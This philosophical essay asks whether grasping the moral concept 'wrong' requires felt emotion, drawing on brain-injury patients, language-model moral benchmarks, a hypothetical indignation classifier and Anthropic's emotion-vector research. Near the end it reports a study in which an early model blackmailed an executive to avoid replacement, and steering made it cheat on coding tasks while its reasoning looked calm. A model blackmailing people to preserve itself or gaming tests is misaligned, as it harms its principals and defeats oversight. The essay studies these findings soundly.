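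One of these patients, known as EVR, lost his job, his savings and his marriage after surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio interviewed him about moral dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. He reasoned about them at least as well as most adults. Roskies concluded that patients like EVR make real moral judgments without the feelings or motivation that usually go with them.

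Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that such interviews concern imaginary people and don't show what a patient judges when he has to decide how to act himself. This objection matters more to Roskies's claim about motivation than to whether the patients can apply the concept, because judging what an imaginary man may do is one way of applying it.

Their verdicts sometimes differ from other people's. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave a set of dilemmas to six patients with this kind of injury. The patients answered most of them much as everyone else did, but they were more willing to approve of harming one person directly to save several, as when someone in hiding smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the whole group. Losing the feelings seems to have changed how they applied the concept in these cases. It is less clear that they applied it wrongly, since philosophers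 disagree about what the person in hiding should do.

People who suffer such an injury in early childhood do much worse. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal cortex injuries before they were sixteen months old. Unlike EVR, they reasoned about moral dilemmas as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. This difference supports Kumar's suggestion that people need emotion to learn moral concepts but not to go on using them. But the evidence from early injuries comes from only two people, and their injuries may have impaired their ability to learn from mistakes of any kind.

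The adult patients therefore provide good evidence about whether people who once had the feelings can apply moral concepts correctly, but almost none about people who never had them. What the patients show about full possession of a concept depends on what full possession requires. The neighbour who lost his sight at forty kept the disposition that Peacocke's condition describes, but EVR's injury may have destroyed the corresponding disposition to judge acts wrong on the basis of indignation. If so, someone who models the concept of wrong on the concept of red must say that EVR lost his full grasp of the concept of wrong during surgery, although he could still explain why it is wrong to steal.

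### Machines that predict verdicts

EVR could rely on what he had learned before his operation. Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, have no such past, although the people who wrote the text had one. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations. Human raters agreed with about 92 per cent of its verdicts on situations that were not in its training data.

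Delphi could handle some changes of circumstance that would trouble McDowell's anthropologist. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong, though nobody had given it a rule about bears. But it made mistakes that few people would make. When someone asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, Delphi answered that they should. It had probably learned that making people happy usually counts in favour of an act, without learning when it doesn't.

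General-purpose models soon did well without this special training. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared ratings of 464 moral scenarios by OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 with people's average ratings. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

Later work shows that such figures can be misleading. In 2025, Sarah Schröder and colleagues made small changes to the wording of scenarios that greatly changed their meaning, and found that the models' responses differed notably from people's. A model can match people's average rating of a scenario because the scenario resembles something in its training text, then go wrong when one altered word makes it a different case. The same year, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that the models they tested tended to answer "no" to questions about what to do in a dilemma,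 so the models' advice could depend on whether the question was about acting or not acting. Newer models may not have these particular problems, but both studies show why a high correlation on a fixed set of cases is weak evidence of how a model will respond to new ones.

Most tests are of this limited kind. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In all but one, the models had to give verdicts, and 52 papers compared the verdicts with some standard, such as the answers of paid volunteers or experts. Sixty-six used a fixed set of cases, which may already be in newer models' training data. Only 33 required the models to justify their answers.

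The survey's most important finding for McDowell's argument is that in almost all the papers, someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts for the model. A scenario might include the fact that a man read his friend's diary without permission, but not the colour of the diary or what he had for lunch. By Snoswell and colleagues' count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract the morally relevant details, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more. Classifying ready-made cases correctly does not show that a model can notice what matters, as McDowell's well-brought-up person does, because whoever wrote the scenario has already selected the relevant facts.

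Unless the models have moral feelings, these studies make it hard to maintain that applying "wrong" correctly to many new cases requires such feelings. The studies don't test full possession of the concept, because they record which verdict a model gives but not what it bases the verdict on. They also don't support the idea that someone could learn the concept in a world without moral feelings, since the models learned from people who had them.

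### Eating the dog

If people condemned only harmful acts, a model might match them by estimating harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues wrote stories designed to exclude harm. In one, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cook and eat it. Many people say this is wrong but struggle to explain why, since nobody suffers. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that people often judge by feeling and look for reasons afterwards.

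In *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, researchers gave stories of this kind to three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5. The models condemned the acts much as people do, though slightly less often, and were less inclined to say that someone should step in to prevent them. The models' ratings of how bothersome an act was predicted how wrong they judged it to be, but their ratings of how harmful it was did not. Human judgments follow the same pattern.

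The models could have learned this pattern from text without being bothered by anything. People who are disgusted by something write about it differently from people who think it dangerous, and a system trained on their writing could reproduce the difference. The study therefore weakens one argument that moral judgment requires feeling. If a pattern in moral verdicts can come from text alone, finding it in human verdicts does not prove that people reach those verdicts by feeling, although there may be other evidence that they do.

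The study bears on correct application only if the human verdicts are right. Perhaps there is nothing wrong with eating a dog that has died in an accident, in which case the models have copied a mistake. The slightly more lenient models may even be closer to the truth than the people.

In a second experiment, the researchers let GPT-5 act as an agent, so it could carry out requests rather than just comment on them. It consistently condemned the taboo acts but often helped with them when asked. In a comparison case where the person openly stated a malicious purpose, it always refused. The researchers see this as a gap between moral judgment and moral action, and a philosopher who thinks that moral judgments must motivate might say that GPT-5 was not really making any. But people also help with things they disapprove of. A butcher may think it wrong to eat a dog and still tell a customer how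 long to cook the meat, because he thinks the decision belongs to the customer. The experiment is about how GPT-5's verdicts affect what it does. It doesn't show whether GPT-5 applies the concept of wrongness correctly or fully possesses it, unless having that concept requires a readiness to act on it.

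## Could a system that predicts human reactions meet the condition?

A reaction predictor could match people's moral verdicts perfectly and still lack the concept *wrong*, because a possession condition concerns how a thinker reaches a verdict. We can see whether such a system could meet an affective input condition by tracing how it gets from the description of an act to the label.

### Eighty-seven per cent

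In a hypothetical case, a housing charity buys a classifier to sort complaints. The classifier was trained on thousands of people's reports of how they felt about various acts. Someone types in that a landlord let himself into a tenant's flat and read her letters. The classifier predicts that 87% of people would feel indignant. Its designers have set it to print "wrong" whenever that figure exceeds 50%, so it prints "wrong".

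An affective input condition for wrong, modelled on Oliver-Skuse's condition for disgusting, might require a person who feels indignation at an act to find it primitively compelling to believe that the act is wrong. Guilt or contempt might be a better choice, but the choice of emotion matters little here, because designers could make the system predict those instead.

The condition requires the thinker to start from her own emotion, whereas the system starts from a number that represents an emotion other people would have. A restaurant inspector who reads that 87% of diners felt sick after eating the oysters doesn't feel sick herself, however accurate the figure is. Some other system might have an internal state that worked like indignation, but this one only forecasts other people's reactions.

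If we changed the condition so that a forecast counted as the right input, many people who obviously have the concept of wrongness would fail it. A person would have to find it compelling to judge an act wrong when she expected most people to be indignant about it. But a girl who sees her brother cheat their grandmother at cards may be indignant without any opinion about what most people would feel. Reformers have often called a practice wrong when they expected most people to be indignant only at them for saying so.

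The step from 87% to "wrong" also depends on a cut-off the designers chose. If they had chosen 90%, the system would have printed "not wrong" for the same landlord. Their reason for choosing 50% is presumably that an act is usually wrong when most people are indignant about it. Frank thought about his disgust in much the same way, trusting it as a driver trusts a fuel gauge. The system's verdict relies on a similar link between a reaction and a value, but the system only predicts the reaction, whereas Frank felt his.

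Peacocke's condition for red requires the thinker to make her judgment for the reason that her experience is as it is. The system does better on this point. If an engineer lowers the forecast to 40% and keeps everything else the same, the label changes, so the system prints "wrong" because of the forecast. But a cause need not be a reason. A doorbell rings because someone pressed the button, but it has no reason for ringing. A thinker who holds a verdict for a reason must hold the verdict, and it is doubtful that printing a label amounts to believing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. The system may represent people's indignation, but it is disposed only to print one of two labels.

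People also give up a verdict when they learn a relevant fact. Suppose the tenant was in hospital and had asked the landlord to read her letters to her over the phone. Anyone who learned this would stop thinking that he had done wrong. Adding this fact to the description lowers the forecast to 12% and changes the label, as it should. Adding instead that the landlord is a much-loved comedian lowers the forecast to 45% and also changes the label, and nothing in the system distinguishes this change from the first. A person who noticed that she was going easy on the comedian because he made her laugh could correct for it.

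### A link that nobody believes

One might reply that the classifier differs from Frank because his judgment depends on a belief that his disgust is reliable, while the classifier has no beliefs about indignation. It goes straight from the number to the label, much as someone who accepts "p and q" infers p without consulting a theory of "and". Its step might therefore count as primitive even though Frank's does not.

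However, the lack of a belief shows at most that the step is primitive, not that it is compelling. A thermostat switches on the heating at 17 degrees without relying on any belief, and nobody thinks it finds that step compelling. Ludwig complained that Peacocke had explained "primitively" but not "compelling". This gap matters here because the classifier seems to meet the part Peacocke explained. One sign that a step is compelling is that a person who decides not to take it can still feel drawn to it. If the designers raise the classifier's cut-off to 90%, it has no remaining tendency to call the landlord's act wrong.

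The link still needs support, even if the classifier can't supply it. The designers chose the cut-off because they thought majority indignation was a good sign of wrongness, and they would have to reconsider if they turned out to be wrong. They are therefore in Frank's position, and the classifier is more like his fuel gauge.

Designers can remove the cut-off by training a system directly on people's moral verdicts, as Delphi's designers did, so that it goes straight from the description of an act to "wrong". But such a system need not contain any forecast of indignation, and without that forecast its verdict has nothing resembling an emotion to start from.

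A system might still develop a forecast that nobody designed, and researchers could look for one. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A similar probe might find a forecast of public indignation inside a system trained only on verdicts. If altering the forecast altered the verdict, the system would be a reaction predictor after all, and the comparison with Frank would apply to it again.

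### Twelve per cent

Suppose the tenant never gave permission, but the forecast falls to 12%. In one version, landlords have been reading tenants' letters for years and people have grown numb to it. In another, a landlords' association has convinced the public that every lease allows it, which is false. The designers retrain the system on new reports, and its forecasts are accurate.

| What happened | Forecast indignation | Label | Did the landlord act wrongly? |
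|---|---|---|---|
| He read the letters without permission | 87% | Wrong | Yes |
| The tenant had asked him to read them | 12% | Not wrong | No |
| He had no permission, but the public is numb | 12% | Not wrong | Yes |
| He had no permission, but the public thinks leases allow it | 12% | Not wrong | Yes |

The label should change when the tenant has given permission, but not when the public has become numb or believed a lie. The system is right in every row if "wrong" on the charity's screen means that most people would condemn the act, but mistaken in the last two if it means that the act is wrong. So "most people would condemn it" and "it is wrong" are different concepts, and they don't always apply to the same acts. The system can also label acts wrong when they aren't. In many places, most people would once have been indignant at a marriage between people of different races, so the system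 would have labelled those marriages wrong.

A relativist like Prinz, who ties wrongness to a culture's sentiments, might accept the new label for the numb public. But he doesn't have to accept it for the deceived public, because those people still disapprove of reading letters without permission and are mistaken only about whether the landlord had permission. So even a relativist needs to distinguish a lasting sentiment from the reaction it produces on a particular occasion, and the system predicts only the reaction.

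The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* says the classical sentimentalists mainly asked which feature of human nature explains why we approve of some things and blame people for others. A system that predicts reactions well might help a psychologist answer that question. But she could know exactly why the public had stopped condemning landlords and still have to decide whether the landlords were acting wrongly.

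The designers could refuse to retrain the system, so that it kept forecasting 87%. This would be much like defining wrongness in terms of people as they actually are. But its forecasts would then reflect the prejudices in the old reports. If the designers had stopped retraining it when most people were indignant about mixed marriages, it would still classify those marriages as wrong.

### Forecasting a better audience

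The designers might instead try to forecast how people would react if they were well informed and impartial. This could work for the deceived public, because the designers could show the lease to one group and not to another, then compare their reactions. If 85% of those who had read it were indignant, the designers could correct the forecast without first deciding whether the landlord had acted wrongly.

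Numbness is harder to correct for. When people stop being indignant about something, they may have stopped caring about something that matters, or they may have realised that it never mattered. Indignation about mixed marriages and indignation about landlords could decline in the same way. The designers might look for a sign that doesn't depend on moral judgment, such as whether people lost their indignation through repetition or through getting to know the people involved. But repetition can also cure people of a prejudice, and getting to know a charming landlord can lead someone to forgive him too easily. To find out how often the sign was wrong, the designers would need to know which acts were wrong. They could define the ideal audience as people who are indignant about all wrong acts and no others, but then they would need to know what was wrong before they could make a forecast.

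If the system's forecasts of an ideal audience's reactions always agreed with the moral facts, its labels would be correct. But someone could still wonder whether everything ideal people would condemn is wrong, so by Frege's test the concept of wrongness would still differ from the concept of what ideal people would condemn. The system would also still start from a forecast rather than a feeling, so it would be no closer to meeting an affective input condition. It might come closer to having the concept of wrongness if "wrong" just means "merits indignation", since what ideal people would feel is presumably a good guide to what an act merits. But on that definition, nobody needs to feel indignation to have the concept.

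### Three kinds of system

The charity's system is a narrow classifier that only attaches labels. Many developers train chatbots with another kind of system, a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. The reward model learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. In a common version, if the first answer scores *a* and the second scores *b*, the predicted probability that people will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

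The chatbot itself is built on a general language model, which can use "wrong" in many kinds of sentences. It can produce an argument that if reading someone's letters is wrong, so is paying their neighbour to read them, or a statement that an act may be wrong even if only 12% of people would object.

Some philosophers think that this ability to draw inferences is most of what having a concept requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the *conceptual role* view, which Piantadosi and Hill defended in 2022. On this view, a concept's meaning depends mostly on how it is connected with other concepts. People don't base concepts such as justice, prime number and quark directly on perception, and a model can learn from text how such concepts are connected. If the view is right, the concept of wrong could be another example.

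The three systems fare very differently depending on what having the concept wrong requires.

| What the concept requires | Narrow classifier | Reward model | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving from felt indignation to the verdict | Not full possession | Not full possession | Not full possession, unless it feels indignation |
| Reliably tracking wrongness | A different concept: most people would condemn this | A different concept: people would prefer this answer | Full possession, if its verdicts follow wrongness when public opinion does not |
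| Drawing the right inferences | None | None | Full possession, if its inferences hold up in new cases |
| Learning the word from people who use it | Deferential possession, but only if it learned from uses of "wrong" | None | Deferential possession |
| Intending to use the word as others do | None | None | Deferential possession, if it can have the intention |

The classifier does badly on the conceptual role view because it can't do anything with "wrong" except apply it. Semler, who thinks that a thinker without feelings could have moral concepts, still suggests that having a concept may involve meeting difficult criteria, such as the *generality constraint*. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The classifier can label the landlord's act "wrong", but it can't suppose that the act is wrong, wonder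 whether it is, or work out what would follow.

Even on the tracking view, it may be unclear which concept the classifier's label expresses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the requirement that a concept have correct and incorrect uses, regardless of what seems correct to the user. Some philosophers think it is enough that other people can assess those uses, and language models plausibly meet that standard. The classifier seems to meet it too, but which concept its label expresses depends on how the charity assesses the label's use. Suppose the classifier outputs "not wrong" in the case of the numb public. If the staff report a fault, they are treating the label as being about wrongness, but if they check the latest survey and find nothing to fix, they are treating it as being about public opinion.

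The reward model is further from having the concept *wrong*, because people prefer answers for many reasons. An answer that explains how to open a tenant's letters without leaving a trace might get a low score because it helps with something wrong or because it is badly written, and the score alone doesn't show which. The score does influence what the chatbot later does, somewhat as moral judgments influence people's plans. But on Wedgwood's account of "ought", the thinker who makes the judgment must also be committed to the plan, and the reward model makes no plans.

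The general language model has the best claim to meeting the condition, but it is harder to test than a person. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* explains why a few correct answers can show that someone understands a concept. People misunderstand what a haiku is in only a limited number of ways, so a short test can rule those out. If language models misunderstand concepts in different ways, they could pass the same test without understanding. For example, a model might correctly explain that a majority can't make an act right, then follow the majority's view about the landlord.

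Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, writing in *Nature*, similarly distinguish producing morally appropriate answers from producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Researchers could run a small test of this with the four landlord cases by telling a model what percentage of people would be indignant in each case and seeing whether its verdict followed the percentage or the tenant's permission. If the verdict followed the permission, that would be evidence that the model was not simply predicting reactions, though it would not show that the model felt indignation.

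Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the right pattern of inferences isn't enough even for the concept that "and" expresses. An electrical circuit that turns on a lamp if and only if two switches are both on follows the pattern for "and", but it doesn't express the concept, because the positions of its switches are not thoughts that could be true or false. They think a language model that follows the pattern doesn't express the concept either, unless its sentences already mean something.

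Peacocke could agree about the circuit, since his condition for "and" was about steps between thoughts. But this makes the meaning of "wrong" depend on the rest of the model's vocabulary. If its words "letter", "tenant" and "permission" are about letters, tenants and permission, a defender of the conceptual role view can say that "wrong" gets its meaning from its relations to them. If none of the model's words are about anything, its inferences won't give "wrong" a meaning.

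### Relying on people who have the concept

A system that doesn't fully possess the concept *wrong* might possess it deferentially, as Burge's patient possessed the concept *arthritis*. The case for this in language models comes mostly from work on names. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on a website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so when Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. She can refer to him because she got his name from people who use it to refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can refer in the same way, because the words they learn from already have a history of meaningful use.

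Kripke, whose work inspired much of this thinking, thought that to borrow the reference of a name, a person must intend to use it as the people he learned it from did. Getting the word from them is not enough. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark got the word from other people, but isn't using it to refer to the emperor. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam also thought that belonging to a linguistic community requires intentions of this kind.

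The charity's classifier would fail Kripke's requirement. Its designers could replace "wrong" with "category 1" and it would work exactly as before, so it can hardly intend to use the word as others do. The answer is less obvious for a general language model. Mandelkern and Linzen say that any such intention must be very undemanding, since most people couldn't describe it if asked. They admit that they have no clear argument that language models can have this intention, but they see no clear argument against it.

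Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people often have these intentions without being able to put them into words, but argue that language models have nothing comparable. A model breaks text into short strings of characters, turns them into numbers and learns to predict which string comes next. The same type of program can learn from proteins or brain scans, and they say nothing in it represents the fact that its numbers stand for words. They also say a model represents "bat" the same way whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so it can't mean one and not the other.

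Their claim about "bat" is at best incomplete. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a model starts with the same list of numbers for a word wherever it occurs, but then repeatedly updates the list using the surrounding words. The model can therefore represent "wrong" differently in "the wrong key" and "it was wrong to read her letters". This undermines one reason for thinking that the model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't show that it does.

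In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea raises a more general objection to the rest of the argument, which is that a description of neurons firing in a human brain doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that they are comparing what the two systems do, not just what they are made of. A New Yorker asked the way to the university remembers facts about the subway and chooses words to express them, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model only has information about which strings tend to follow which. But the model trained only to predict the next Othello move came to represent the board in the process.

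Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald argue that, if this is right, a model's ability to refer to new things is evidence that it has beliefs and intentions. Semler, by contrast, argued in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025) that the systems that existed when she wrote had no mental states, whether judged by their behaviour or their internal representations. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

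Some arguments that language models' outputs have meaning don't require the models to have intentions, but they give less support to the claim that models have concepts. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the meaning of a model's outputs to its designers' intentions. This is plausible for the charity's classifier, since the word on the screen means whatever the designers meant by it. But the "E" on a fuel gauge also means "empty" because its designers intended it to, and the gauge doesn't have the concept *empty*. Burge's patient, by contrast, believed that he had arthritis in his thigh and was afraid of it. If a system's words have meaning but it has no thoughts, it doesn't possess the concept *wrong*, even deferentially.

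Theories of names may also misidentify what "wrong" refers to. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system's name for something can refer to the main cause of the information it received about that thing in training. For "Peano", that cause is presumably Peano. For "wrong", it might be people's disapproval, because people usually call an act wrong when they disapprove of it, whether or not it is wrong. A model's word "wrong" would then refer to what people condemn. But the same reasoning would apply to a child who learned the word from her parents, and her word doesn't just mean "what my parents condemn". Steffen Koch defends a causal account of names in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025). According to a critical reply by Green, *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Koch suggests extending the account to words for natural and social kinds. Extending it to moral words would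 need a further argument.

If a model can defer, it matters whom it defers to. Burge's patient relied on doctors, but there is no similar group of recognised experts on what is wrong, and a language model learns from reformers and bigots alike. It should not defer to the majority's verdicts, or it will do no better than the classifier when the public is numb. But people also use "wrong" to argue that the majority is mistaken. A model that deferred to the whole practice of using the word, including these arguments, could think with the ordinary concept even when it copied a common error. If it then said that the landlord had done nothing wrong, it would be mistaken, whereas a classifier that only had the concept "most people would condemn this" would correctly report public opinion by giving the same answer.

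This kind of deference depends on people who have the concept independently of the system. *Technohybridism* (2026) discusses how a community's use of words might change once the outputs of language models become part of it. Suppose the charity's staff start calling acts wrong only because the classifier labels them wrong, and its designers retrain it on the staff's reports. The staff and the classifier would then depend on each other. If everyone else did the same as the staff, there would be nobody left who had the concept independently, so neither the staff nor the classifier could get it from anyone else.

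## Would emotion-like states that are not felt be enough?

A system that only predicts other people's indignation has no indignation of its own to start from. But an AI system might have a state that works as indignation does in people but isn't felt. Whether the system could then meet an affective input condition depends on whether the condition requires a feeling or only a state with the right causes and effects. Philosophers have debated the same question about sight.

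### Perfect blindsight

Real blindsight is a poor substitute for seeing. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) describes an experiment in which a patient with blindsight has a pen in front of him but says there is nothing to pick up. When the experimenter urges him to try anyway, he reliably picks up the pen. He would not have reached for it without prompting, because nothing seemed to him to be there.

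Imagine a woman called Ruth who has no visual experiences. When she faces a ripe tomato in daylight, she immediately believes, without prompting, that it is red. She can tell scarlet from crimson, and she withholds judgement if she knows the lighting is unusual. Ivanov discusses an idealised form of blindsight like this, in which unconscious visual states guide belief and reasoning much as experiences do in other people. He thinks it is at least conceivable, and he treats it as a challenge to his own view that colour concepts require experience. If Ruth's visual states guide her beliefs and reasoning as other people's do, why should it matter that they are not conscious?

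Peacocke's condition for red excludes Ruth, because red′ is a felt quality and she feels nothing. It also excludes the device user, who relied on a belief about how the factory had wired her device. Ruth needs no such belief, because she finds it compelling to judge that the tomato is red when she is in a certain visual state. She would meet a new condition that mentioned this state instead of red′, so anyone who prefers the original condition has to explain what the feeling adds.

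### Knowing which property red is

Campbell answers that experience gives us knowledge of what our concepts refer to. Ivanov quotes his example of two people on a high observation platform. One of them grips the railing and stares at her hands while the other talks about "that building". She can work out that he means the building he is looking at, but Campbell says she doesn't understand "that building" until she looks up. By looking, she learns which building it is, and this knowledge guides and justifies what she then thinks about it. Campbell first applied this idea to concepts of shape and later extended it to colour. On his view, someone who attends to a tomato's redness thereby knows which property the concept red stands for.

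One could reply that the frightened woman already has the speaker's concept deferentially. But Ruth is a bigger problem for Campbell. If she turned towards the building, her unconscious visual states would single it out, and she could point or walk to it. Campbell needs a reason to deny that she knows which building it is.

Campbell and Cassam took opposite sides on questions like this in their 2014 book, *Berkeley's Puzzle*. Frey (2015), in a review with the same title, explains that both start from an argument by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley. Berkeley held that our concepts come from experience and that experience acquaints us only with itself. He concluded that we cannot think of things that exist when nobody perceives them.

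Campbell rejects the natural reply to Berkeley, which is that experiences represent tables and trees. He says that all our accounts of representation are causal in some way, and that a completely unconscious state could have the same causes and represent the same things. Experience would then add nothing to our understanding. He concludes that experience must be a relation to the things themselves, so that when someone sees a tomato, the tomato's own colour makes up what her experience is like. Ruth has no experience of the tomato, so she does not stand in this relation to it.

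Cassam defends the natural answer, which is that experience represents things as persisting and taking up space whether or not anyone perceives them. He accepts that unconscious perceptual states can do this too, and therefore that consciousness isn't essential for grasping concepts of objects. He doesn't see this as a problem, because he set out only to explain how experience *can* give us such concepts, not to show that nothing else could.

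Cassam also doubts that Campbell's relation explains what it is supposed to. In *Tackling Berkeley's Puzzle*, he points out that gold has the atomic number 79, but nobody gets the concept of an atomic number by looking at gold, even if the gold is part of the experience. Similarly, being in contact with a table that exists independently of us does not by itself give us the idea that it exists independently.

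Campbell assumes that experience is necessary and asks what it must be like for this to be so. A reader who doesn't share that assumption could conclude instead that if unconscious states could represent everything that experience represents, perhaps experience isn't necessary. Frey isn't fully satisfied with either Campbell's or Cassam's position, but he thinks Campbell has found something that needs explaining and that Cassam doesn't fully appreciate its importance.

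Colour may be a better case for Campbell than tables are. People can see that tomatoes are red, but nobody can see a thing's atomic number or its independence from perceivers. Cassam's concession is about concepts such as apple and suitcase, so someone could accept it and still hold that colour concepts require consciousness.

Ivanov takes roughly this line, although he thinks Campbell requires too little. Someone might attend to a coloured thing in poor viewing conditions and learn to recognise its colour in those conditions without acquiring the ordinary concept of that colour. Ivanov therefore requires the kind of experience that would let someone work out what the colour essentially is. But Ruth would also say that orange is between red and yellow, and she would find it as obvious as anyone else does. If her unconscious states have all the effects of colour experience, Ivanov can't point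 to anything she would fail to work out.

He can still say that Ruth has less reason for her beliefs, because he thinks the information available in blindsight would justify a belief less well than experience does, if at all. Roessler, in *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Knowledge*, notes that common sense also treats perceptual experience as a source of knowledge that is unavailable in blindsight. This is easy to accept about the patient with the pen, who thought he was guessing, but harder to accept about Ruth, who is as reliable as her neighbours and no more inclined than they are to think she is guessing.

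### Indignation that nobody feels

The zombie that Semler discusses relates to indignation roughly as Ruth relates to sight. Semler relies on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, and *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, memory and other mental work. The zombie has only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand away from a hot stove without feeling pain.

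Suppose the zombie hears about the landlord who read his tenant's letters, and goes into a state that makes it raise its voice, keep returning to the subject and immediately judge that he acted wrongly. It would fail an affective input condition that required felt indignation, but meet one that required only a state that functions like indignation.

Semler gives further arguments for requiring only such a state. On sensitivity to moral considerations, she says that it matters whether an agent acquires the relevant information, not how. She also points out that someone who has never touched sandpaper can have the concept of it, as long as she knows that it is rough. But sandpaper, like itching powder, is an easy case because we can explain it by its effects, such as smoothing wood. A sentimentalist doubts that we can explain wrongness this way to someone who has never been indignant.

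The zombie is still awkward for sentimentalists. If they say that it lacks the concept because its judgments have the wrong basis, they make a feeling essential to grasping the concept even though a thinker without the feeling would make all the same judgments. That isn't contradictory, but it needs more support than the comparison with red provides, since Ruth raises the same doubt about red.

The zombie example shows at most that the input state wouldn't have to be felt. It doesn't show that any current AI system could meet the condition, because none is a functional duplicate of a human being. We would still need to know how much of indignation's role in people a machine's state would have to play.

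### Anger as a judgment

Vaidya thinks that a machine could be angry if it could make the right judgment. His argument draws on how people control their emotions. In one example, Carlos has learned to use breathing exercises to slow his heart and calm himself until he feels almost nothing, while keeping in mind that someone has harmed him. Vaidya says that Carlos is still angry. If so, neither the feeling nor the bodily changes are essential to anger, which leaves only the judgment.

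Vaidya then argues that machines will eventually have general intelligence, which he takes to be a sign of access consciousness, and that access consciousness brings the ability to make judgments and act on them. He thinks this ability is enough for some emotions but not others. On his view, a machine without feelings could be angry but not in a rage.

Vaidya considers the objection that Carlos's anger turns into a different kind of anger as the feeling changes, and replies that Carlos would then have a new kind of anger every time his heart slowed slightly, even if he noticed no difference. This is a fair reply, but a simpler objection is that Carlos has stopped being angry and just remembers that someone wronged him. People often say they are no longer angry about something but still think it was wrong. Vaidya points out that Carlos keeps his judgment and can act on it later, but a magistrate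 who was never angry with the culprit could do the same.

Even if Vaidya is right about anger, being angry would not help a machine meet an affective input condition for the concept of wrong. He quotes Martha Nussbaum's view that anger requires several beliefs, including that someone willingly did significant damage and that it would be right to punish them. A machine would already need moral concepts to believe that punishment would be right, so the condition couldn't explain what it is to have those concepts. Zagzebski's account of emotions raised a similar problem for Oliver-Skuse.

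On Vaidya's view, it is also hard to have an emotion one doesn't endorse. He says that someone who feels afraid on a bridge she judges to be perfectly safe may have feelings typical of fear without having the emotion. But an input condition requires emotions that can occur without the judgment, as when people feel disgust at oddly shaped chocolate but decline to call it disgusting. To meet this condition, a machine would need a state that came before its judgment and inclined it towards that judgment.

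### Steering a model towards desperation

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how Sofroniew and colleagues at the company looked for states connected with emotions inside one of its language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each one. They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion, which they called an *emotion vector*.

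The researchers checked that the vectors responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says he has taken the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose changes. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. The researchers also had the model choose between pairs of tasks from a list of 64, and it tended to choose tasks that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions.

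To test whether the vectors affected behaviour or merely accompanied it, the researchers *steered* the model, artificially strengthening or weakening a pattern while the model ran. In one scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant and learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it. It also learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An unreleased early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed people in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the rate to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Anthropic says that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

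Other vectors had less predictable effects. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but with strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. In separate programming tasks with no honest solution, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical.

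Anthropic calls these states "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do. The company says the results don't show whether the model feels anything, and it doesn't claim the model has emotions the way a human does.

These experiments provide good evidence that a pattern associated with an emotion can change what a model does, but they did not test an affective input condition. The main outcomes were blackmail and cheating, not judgments that something was wrong. In an example that comes closer, a user asked for help getting young, low-income, high-spending people to use a product more, and the "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning about the request. Something like indignation may have led the model to judge the request harmful, or the model may have recognised the harm first and the vector may have become active as a result.

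### What else an emotion does

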